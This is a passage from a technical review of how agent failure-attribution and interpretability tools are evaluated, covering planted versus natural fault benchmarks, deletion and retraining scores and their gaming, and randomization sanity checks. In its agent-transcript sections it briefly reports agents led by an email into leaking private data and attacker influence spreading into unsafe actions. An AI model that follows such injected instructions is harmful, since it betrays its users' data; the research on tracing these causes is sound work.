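Tools score much higher on benchmarks with planted faults than on those with natural ones. Jin and colleagues ran the same tools on both. Their own tool, ReCast, is trained on step labels to score each step from a language model's hidden states. ASCon and StepFinder are also trained on step labels, but they use the text. MASPrism has no such training. It looks for steps to which a language model assigns low probability and uses attention to trace them back to earlier steps. The judge reads the transcript one step at a time. The last three columns of the table show results on natural failures labelled by humans.

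| Tool | Who&When Pro (planted) | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.7% | 16.4% | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge | 63.6% | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% |
| MASPrism | 10.9% | 33.9% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder | 69.8% | 22.9% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| ASCon | 82.7% | 26.3% | 21.8% | 31.0% |
| ReCast | 91.4% | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% |

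ReCast's drop from 91.4% to 45.4% isn't a pure measure of transfer, because the training data and the source of the labels changed along with the kind of fault. The three trained tools learned from other runs of *Who&When Pro* for the planted column, and from ReCast-2K, a collection of 1,496 natural failures, for the other columns. Three language models voted on the ReCast-2K labels, and people reviewed the 384 runs that the votes left unsettled.

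The judge gives a cleaner comparison because it had no training for either. Its score halves between planted runs and short natural ones. Some of that is due to run length, which one can allow for by asking how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score a tool covers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

After allowing for chance, the judge scores 0.51 on the planted runs and between 0.14 and 0.19 on the three natural sets, so the planted faults are much easier to find.

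Planted scores may still be useful for ranking tools, since ReCast, ASCon and StepFinder come in the same order in every column. But MASPrism does far worse than random choice on planted faults and is second only to ReCast on the short natural runs, so a team that chose tools by their planted scores would have dropped it. The position of the faults probably has much to do with this difference, because a tool that traces blame backwards will do badly if half the faults are in the last two steps.

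The results on CORRECT-Error are similarly odd. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues had a Qwen judge search each log by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. It found 59.9% of the planted errors in CORRECT-Error but only 2.7% of the natural ones in the short Who&When runs. With the same procedure, GPT-4o found 9.7% of the planted errors and 22.2% of the natural ones. A judge that always chose the first half, or always the second, would finish at the same end of every log, so Qwen's result may mean that many of the planted errors lie near one end. OAT, which scored 56.5% on CORRECT-Error and 16.7% on the short natural runs, might also have benefited from where the planted errors lie.

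Planted faults aren't always easy to locate. Wang and colleagues used long coding runs, in which the median failure has 129 steps. A language model named the exact planted step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has 1,140 long failures labelled by people, and the best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time. Short runs and conspicuous faults explain some of the high scores on *Who&When Pro*, and a more careful benchmark could avoid both.

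### Checking a planted benchmark

To build such a benchmark, the engineer with the Lyon logs first needs to decide where to plant the faults. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) planted faults in mathematics runs and then sampled three versions of the data, with the faults mostly in the first, middle or last third of the run, because the labelled steps in Who&When tend to come early. An engineer without step labels doesn't know where the natural faults are, but can report the tool's accuracy on all three versions. The early version matters most for failures like the Lyon one, where seven steps follow the mistake.

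A planted fault should not be recognizable from its wording. For the Lyon run, the engineer could change only the account number in step 3. Alternatively, the engineer could have the agent generate step 3 repeatedly, with no hidden instruction, until it picks the wrong account by itself. If it does so 5% of the time, this takes about 20 attempts per fault. To check the wording, the engineer can train a word-count classifier on other tasks, then show it the original and faulty versions of each step. It should pick the faulty one about half the time. A much better score means that the wording reveals which version is faulty.

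If a hidden instruction made the agent err, the hidden states recorded during that step also reflect the instruction, and a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the mistake. The engineer should run the finished transcript through the model again without the instruction and use the hidden states from that run.

Harmless edits serve as controls. The engineer edits step 3 by the same method but keeps the right account number and changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the search filters. The agent then continues as usual. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* describes a related control in ReplayRCA, a system that compares each changed action with a "placebo" that restores the original one. The failure rate after harmless edits estimates $b$ in the formula above. The engineer should also run the tool on the edited transcripts. If its score for step 3 rises as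 much after a harmless edit as after a wrong account number, it is detecting edits rather than faults.

Any tool trained or tuned on planted labels also needs a test on kinds of fault it hasn't seen. Jin and colleagues kept all runs of the same task on one side of the split between training and test data, which prevents a tool from memorizing tasks, but the tool can still learn what each kind of planted fault looks like. For the Lyon run, the engineer would leave every wrong-identifier fault out of training and then test on those alone.

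Another method plants the fault outside the agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places interceptors between agents and their tools to send calls to the wrong tool or make them time out, without changing the agent's logic. Each fault's location is recorded separately. In the Lyon run, the lookup at step 2 could return the two account numbers with their shop names swapped. The agent would then write step 3 in its normal style and make the wrong query because of the swap. The style would no longer reveal the fault, but the label would move to step 2, and the agent would have made no mistake. Such runs test whether an interpretability tool can trace a failure to bad input rather than spot a bad decision.

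A small set of natural failures with step labels is still the most direct check. With 50 such runs, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to separate two similar tools but small enough to easily detect a fall from 91% to 45%.

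## Do deletion scores measure whether the right part was found?

Planted faults come with labels, but an engineer would rather test a tool on the failures the agent actually produces. Deletion scores, the most common of the proxy scores that need no step labels, seem to allow this. The engineer removes the steps the tool blames, gives the rest of the transcript to the outcome scorer, and records how far the predicted probability of failure falls. Researchers usually take a large fall as a sign that the tool found the steps that mattered.

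### Computing the scores on one run

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes parts one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give it as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

averaged over all inputs, where $f$ is the model's output, $x^{(0)}$ is the complete input and $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals. Higher is better. Researchers also run it in reverse, removing the lowest-scored parts first, and then lower is better.

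The deletion score is the average of $f$ itself along the same path, so with the same removals it equals $f(x^{(0)})$ minus the AOPC. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scored parts back. Two other scores make a single cut. If $e$ is the set of top-scored parts, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

where $x \setminus e$ is the input without those parts. This is how Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define them. They reversed the original sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

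An invented outcome scorer for the Lyon run gives an empty transcript a failure probability of 0.10. It adds 0.05 for the wrong query at step 3, 0.15 for the error message at step 4, 0.20 for the retry at step 8 and 0.10 for each of the other four retries. Steps 1, 2 and 10 add nothing, so the full run gets 0.90.

Tool A blames step 8 most, then step 4, then step 5. Removing them in that order lowers the probability to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, so the AOPC is (0.20 + 0.35 + 0.45)/4 = 0.25. Tool B blames step 3 most, then steps 8 and 4.

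| Score over three steps | Tool A (8, 4, 5) | Tool B (3, 8, 4) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.78 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.22 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sufficiency (higher is better) | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.56 |

All five scores rank tool A higher, even though its top three steps don't include the decisive one. This ranking is correct for faithfulness, because this scorer barely uses step 3. But an engineer who read the scores as evidence about the agent's mistake would pick the wrong tool.

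Deletion scores can also be wrong about the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives 0.90 to any run with at least one retry and 0.30 to any run with none. Removing one of the Lyon run's five retries leaves the prediction at 0.90, so a test that removes one step at a time would make retries seem irrelevant. Removing all five would lower the prediction to 0.30. One of the measures that Tomsett and colleagues examined has this weakness. It is called faithfulness, in a narrower sense than the one used here, and is the correlation between the parts' attribution scores and the changes in output when each part is removed alone.

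### Retraining after removal

An input with parts missing may look like nothing the model saw in training. If its confidence falls, the reason may be that it lost important evidence or simply that the input is strange. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), from 2019, tries to separate the two:

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test input.
2. Remove the same share of top-scored parts from each one.
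3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test inputs. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

The retrained model has seen reduced inputs before, so their strangeness should no longer matter. But Hsia and colleagues object that it is no longer the model anyone wanted to explain. ROAR also gives one score for a whole method, so it can't rate the map for a single image or the blame in a single run. Liu and colleagues, in their synthetic benchmarks for explanation methods, warn that retraining may be inaccurate when features are strongly correlated. The retries in the Lyon run are an example, because a scorer retrained without step 8 can learn to use step 7 or step 9 instead, and its accuracy hardly changes.

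Retraining an image network many times is slow, but retraining is less of a problem for agents because the outcome scorer is often a logistic regression on stored hidden states, which trains in seconds. Running the model again on every shortened transcript to get new hidden states would take longer.

### When the gaps give away the answer

Retraining creates a new problem because the model can learn from the pattern of missing parts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then classify the picture by the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

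They tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels an attribution method had selected. With the most revealing masks, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal. Then

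$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. ROAR is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask reveals about the class. The last term offsets the second, but it falls to zero if the network can work out the mask from the picture. The network can nearly do this when every removed pixel gets the same colour, because even a small network could then spot the filled pixels almost without error.

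The fix is to make the replacement pixels harder to notice. Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | One fill colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
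| Highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-scored first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-scored first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference, so the resulting evaluation, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

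The positions of removed steps in a transcript can leak the outcome in the same way. If a tool tends to pick late steps in failed runs and early steps in successful ones, a scorer retrained after removal could predict the outcome from where the gaps are, without understanding any of the text. Renumbering the remaining steps would hide some of the evidence, but a transcript that begins with a database error and no plan would still show that early steps are missing. Averaging neighbouring pixels can help hide a gap in an image, but the steps of a transcript can't be averaged like this.

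*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found a bias that ROAD shares with ROAR, so ROAD's better agreement doesn't prove that it measures the right thing. The researchers blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses neither the network nor the picture, so it can't add information about what the network does. For each of two kinds of blur, they made 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of the 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78, though some of the improvements were small.

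The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid blocks. When Song and colleagues erased half of each bird photograph as randomly scattered pixels, a retrained network still classified 71% correctly. When they erased the same area as one randomly placed rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%. Neither rule uses any information about the network, yet ROAR would score the rectangle far higher.

They also constructed a small case in which a map improves its score by losing all its information. Two coins are tossed, and the label is the result of the first coin. A map marks whichever coin a given model relies on. If half the models rely on the second coin, removing the marked coin often leaves the first coin, which still gives the label. A map that always marks the first coin contains no information about any of the models, but removing that coin always destroys the label, so the map's ROAR score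 is perfect.

Agents present a similar problem. A tool that always blamed retries would do well under ROAR if retries predict failure in the data, regardless of what a particular scorer relied on. The bias towards blocks probably has an equivalent in agent runs, because neighbouring steps often repeat one another. Removing steps 5 to 9 of the Lyon run takes out every retry, while removing five scattered steps would leave some. Song and colleagues tested only images and expect the bias to look different in text, but a comparison with random blocks of consecutive steps would be a simple precaution.

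### Scores that disagree

If deletion scores all measured faithfulness, they should rank methods in a similar order. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with one CIFAR-10 network, four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network. They removed pixels by setting them to either the average colour or random colours.

When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best if average colours replaced them, and SHAP ranked best if random colours did. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first reversed the order, putting the edge detector among the best two methods and gradient times input last.

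An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, such as sky, and painting over them removes little information. Setting the pixels along an edge to the average colour doesn't remove the edge, because the outline remains with a different contrast. So a method that ignores the network can still score well because of how the test fills in pixels.

Tomsett and colleagues then ranked the methods separately for each of 10,000 images and measured how well the rankings agreed across images with Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic the TraceElephant annotators used. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Some of the disagreement may be real, since one method could describe the network well on frogs and badly on ships, but nobody can separate real differences from noise in the score without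 true maps. Either way, an engineer can't assume that the tool with the best average AOPC gives the best account of the run they are debugging.

Even when AOPC was computed on the same pixels and only the fill colour changed, the correlation between the scores across images ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are, and recommend that people repeat the checks on their own model and data.

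### High scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that someone can raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving the explanations. A text with words cut out is easy to tell from a normal one, so they trained a detector to do that and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier:

- If the text is complete, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal prediction.
- If the text contains only the highlighted words for a label, the wrapper reports full confidence in that label.
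- If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper reports no confidence in it.

On complete film reviews, the classifier's accuracy did not change and its explanations usually stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness scores changed a lot.

| How the words were chosen | Ordinary classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
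| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method did without it.

A scorer could behave like this by accident, even though an engineer checking their own tool has no reason to cheat. If most incomplete logs in its training data came from runs that crashed, the scorer may have learned that a gap means failure. Removing any step would then raise the predicted probability of failure, and every tool would score poorly.

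One proposed fix is to add randomly shortened copies of the training inputs, so that the scorer is used to gaps. This seems sensible for outcome scorers and takes little extra work. It makes the test fairer to the scorer but doesn't rule out all ways to game it. A test called EVAL-X, meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, trains a separate evaluator on texts with random words hidden, then checks whether it can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues defeated it with a table of word counts, by highlighting the words in each review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words it matched the classifier's 92.5% almost exactly.

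The same trick would work on transcripts. A tool that highlighted phrases such as "no records found" whenever the scorer predicted failure would probably satisfy such an evaluator, even though it never examined the scorer's internals and would miss step 3 of the Lyon run.

### Comparing deletion scores with a known location

Artificial pictures let researchers compare a proxy score with the true answer. When Domeniconi and colleagues did this with their coloured shapes, Average Drop agreed least with the true location and their composite score, ARCC, agreed most.

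Average Drop, like sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted pixels, so a map that highlights the whole picture gets a perfect score. The researchers tested a slightly less obvious fake map on 1,000 ordinary photographs, giving every pixel a score of 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. It did about as well as real maps on Average Drop, and it also scored well on an older composite metric that penalizes highlighting too much.

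ROAD gave the fake a low score. Their version removes a share $k$ of the pixels in both orders and averages the difference over several shares:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[f(x_{\text{lowest first},\,k}) - f(x_{\text{highest first},\,k})\big]$$

To do well on ROAD, a map has to identify both what matters and what doesn't. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so a sharp map and a hazy one that rank them identically get the same score. ARCC combines ROAD with measures of how compact and how stable the map is. On a second collection, of artificial birds, ROAD and ARCC agreed with the reference about equally well. But that reference is partly based on removing parts of the bird, so we'd expect a removal score to agree with it.

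These results support using ROAD over Average Drop. They are weaker evidence about finding a faulty step, because only the shape could predict the class in those pictures, whereas retries and error messages also predict an agent's failure.

### Taking a step out of a transcript

Removing step 3 from the Lyon run leaves the error message at step 4 without the query that produced it. A scorer might react to that mismatch, much as the language model in Wang and colleagues' experiments tended to blame the message after a gap. Removing the tool call together with its result would avoid the mismatch, but then the engineer couldn't tell whether the wrong query or the error message had mattered.

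Another option, which Liu and colleagues describe as the statistical ideal, is to replace the missing part with what usually appears there given everything else in the input. This wouldn't help with step 3. The remaining steps include an error about one particular account and five more queries to it, so the most plausible replacement is a query with that same wrong account number, which would restore the mistake.

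If the scorer reads hidden states, "removing a step" can also mean two things. The engineer can delete the step's text and have the language model read the shortened transcript, which changes the hidden states of every later step. Or the engineer can keep the original hidden states and leave out those of step 3 when pooling. The second method takes less compute, but the later states may still carry the wrong account number, so it can remove less than it appears to.

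Either way, the test measures how the scorer responds to an edited transcript, and the agent is not run again. Without the query at step 3, there would have been no error and no retries, but the edited transcript still contains them. Only continuing the agent from that point would show what it would have done.

A deletion score can still detect a tool whose rankings don't reflect the scorer's behavior. If removing the tool's top three steps lowers the predicted probability of failure no more than removing three random steps of similar length, it is doubtful that the tool describes the scorer. Redundant steps, such as the retries, can also produce this result, so the engineer should try removing larger groups before rejecting the tool.

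### Removal tests on agent transcripts

Several papers from 2026 remove or hide parts of a fixed transcript, although they mostly explain why an agent took a particular action, not why its run failed. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the transcript to a language model one part at a time and record how likely the agent's action has become:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid c_1, \dots, c_i) - \log p(a \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

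where $a$ is the action and $c_i$ is the newly revealed part. Within the parts that raise the likelihood most, they score each sentence by adding two quantities. One is how much the likelihood falls when the sentence is missing, and the other is how well the sentence supports the action by itself. These are close relatives of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method pointed to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, it found the sentence in an email that told the agent to leak private data.

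Qian and colleagues validated their method on a small set of eight runs that they built. They had five people mark the sentences behind each action and kept only the sentences that all five marked. The method ranked one of these sentences first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for removal alone. These percentages match 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may be two cases. The test covered only sentences within parts that the method had already selected. The evidence for how well it selects the part itself, which corresponds to choosing a step, consists of case studies.

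Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested both approaches on 1,349 runs in which one earlier part carries a label as the main cause of an action. Language models helped to write the labels, and people reviewed them. The removal score is the average loss of log-likelihood per token when part $c_i$ is missing from transcript $\tau$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau \setminus c_i)\big]$$

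where $y$ is the action and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Removal ranked the labelled part first in 53.7% of runs, and revealing the transcript part by part did so in 36.9%. The actions were of three kinds: doing the user's task, doing something unsafe, and refusing to. Pooling them by the position of the cause gives a different picture.

| Position of the labelled cause | Runs | Removal | Part by part |
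|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 511 | 92% | 45% |
| Further back | 838 | 30% | 32% |
| All runs | 1,349 | 54% | 37% |

Removal's advantage comes entirely from runs where the cause is right next to the action. A rule that always named the part just before the action would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs, or 38%, which is slightly better than revealing the transcript part by part. Removal beats that rule by 16 points, so it does use the content. But when the cause was further back, as in the Lyon run, removal was wrong 70% of the time.

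The unsafe actions suggest why. For some of them, Chen and colleagues also labelled the parts that spread the attacker's influence and the later parts that carried out the harmful action. The three parts with the highest removal scores included 64% to 90% of the parts that carried out the action, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the parts that spread the attack. Later parts often repeat what earlier ones introduced, so the action remains likely when an early part is removed. Step 3 would have the same problem. If the engineer removed it, the error message and five retries would still make "no orders went to Lyon" a likely answer.

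Which language model reads the transcript also matters. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) asked 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1 agents, such as which earlier step supplied a booking number. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Small open models then scored the transcripts in place of GPT-4.1.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
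|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one step at a time | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| Removing random groups (ContextCite) | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Scoring growing prefixes | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Gradients directed at the question | 38% | 57% | 54% |

The figures are the share of questions for which each method ranked the labelled source first. Only the gradient method, which is the researchers' own, received the question. The other methods therefore gave the same ranking for every question about an action, even where the right answers differed, so the comparison underrates them. The missing question can't explain why scoring prefixes ranked the labelled source first for a quarter of the questions with one small model and almost never with another. A team that uses a stand-in model for deletion scores should try more than one.

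Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the failures in Who&When, using gradients instead of removal. It found 23.8% of the labelled steps in the short runs, slightly fewer than the 26.0% found by always naming the second step. In the long runs it found 15.5%, compared with 12.1% for always naming the last step.

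## Do randomization checks catch explanations that ignore the model?

Unlike deletion scores, which change the input, randomization checks keep the input, randomize the model's weights, and test whether the explanation changes. This is useful because an explanation can look sensible without depending on the model. For example, an edge detector's outline of a bird seems to explain why a network answered "bird", but the outline would be the same if the network's weights were random.

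In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned from the true labels.

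The two checks, randomizing the weights and shuffling the labels, used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Explanations from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its pictures barely changed when the weights were random, and with shuffled labels they still highlighted most of the digit.

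A network with a single layer shows where the outlines come from. Suppose that it slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over the picture and adds up the positive results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the filter's result at that place is positive and 0 otherwise. In a flat patch of sky, $a$ follows the same pattern everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random.

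Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The bird in the input image was still recognizable in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the scores changed, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. It stayed well above zero when they used only the sizes. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether preprocessing removes the signs.

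### A map can be right both times

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map that stays the same after the network is randomized isn't necessarily wrong. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so random and trained networks both respond mostly to it, and a good method should highlight it in both cases.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object each time, and its maps looked clearly different from a random network's. The evidence is limited to example pictures for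 two methods, but the examples show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model. The check also no longer separates guided backpropagation from plain gradients, since both pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the measure of similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It takes matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps and multiplies two fractions, one for the patches' average scores and one for how far their scores vary together. The second fraction is

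$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where cov is the covariance, var is the variance and $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and this fraction is tiny. The check counts low similarity as success, so a method that returns random numbers gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their good results.

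Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues compared two groups of inputs to a unit with random weights, where every input in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the other. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, their formula gives a probability of about 3% that the small inputs contribute more than the large ones.

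They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation beat the gradient methods on a deletion test over 1,000 photographs, the opposite of the randomization check's ranking. Deletion tests have their own biases, so this result doesn't settle which ranking is right. They advise using randomization only as a pass-or-fail test and not to rank the methods that pass.

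### Revised checks

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes much of noisy methods' advantage. With this change, plain gradients did worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

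The other repair drops the pairwise comparison. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A method that returns noise both times gets about 0, so noise no longer wins. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was best on every task, and none became as disordered as pure noise. The test still assumes that a random network deserves a messier map, which needn't be true of a picture with one object in it.

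Passing a randomization check shows only that a tool's maps depend on the model's weights. The maps can still point to the wrong place, but researchers continue to read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer check to a new image model, found low similarity after randomization, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

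### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Planted watermarks and marker words test whether a method highlights something the evaluator already knows about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would alert a user who doesn't know what to look for.

They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They accepted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. These are SSIM values for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

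| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row looks good, because the maps point to the tag when the network relies on it. The second row should be much lower, since the normal network ignores the tag. But on the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the network used it.

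The last row applies to a user who has only ordinary images. The guided backpropagation maps look much the same for both networks. The gradient maps differ more, but noise lowers SSIM, and two normal networks trained separately would also give somewhat different maps, so the user couldn't conclude from the difference that anything was wrong. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

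Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When people were not warned about shortcuts, their median rating for a shortcut network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. After a warning, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user must already suspect the tag.

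*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that explanations often contain a good deal of information about an unknown shortcut, though people often can't see it. That information would help someone who can compare the network with a second one that lacks the shortcut, but an engineer with one outcome scorer usually doesn't have a second network like that.

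An outcome scorer could rely on the date format in the first message because a logging change coincided with a week when the agent failed more often. A faithful tool would then blame step 1. If that step also contains a plan, an engineer may start looking for a flaw in the plan.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Two studies of chest X-rays compared saliency maps with places that experts marked. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.024 to 0.224 on collapsed lungs, while a network trained directly on outlines scored 0.404. On pneumonia, they scored 0.160 to 0.519, while a network trained on boxes scored 0.596.

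Five of the eight methods failed the weight-randomization check on collapsed lungs, but only two failed it on pneumonia, which supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that the result depends on the task.

*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) found that all seven saliency methods it tested did worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind the benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It also did better when the network was more confident.

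When a map is bad, neither comparison shows whether the map misdescribes the network or the network relies on the wrong part of the image. *RoentMod* tests the network more directly by adding artificial signs of a disease to normal chest X-rays and measuring how the predictions change. If the prediction for a disease that wasn't added rises, the network is probably using a shortcut. The equivalent for agents is to change a step, record how the outcome scorer responds, and then check whether the tool describes that response correctly.

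### Random baselines inside language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar check to tools that read hidden states. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper put 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, and a probe on its hidden states still predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives different words different hidden states, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment, so the probe had found information in the text that the network never learned to use.

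A sparse autoencoder is another tool for reading hidden states. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the $z_j$ are zero, and each direction $d_j$ ideally stands for one recognizable concept, such as "the tool returned an error". A step-scoring tool built on these concepts could then explain why it blames a particular step.

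In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders recover known directions. They built artificial hidden states from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

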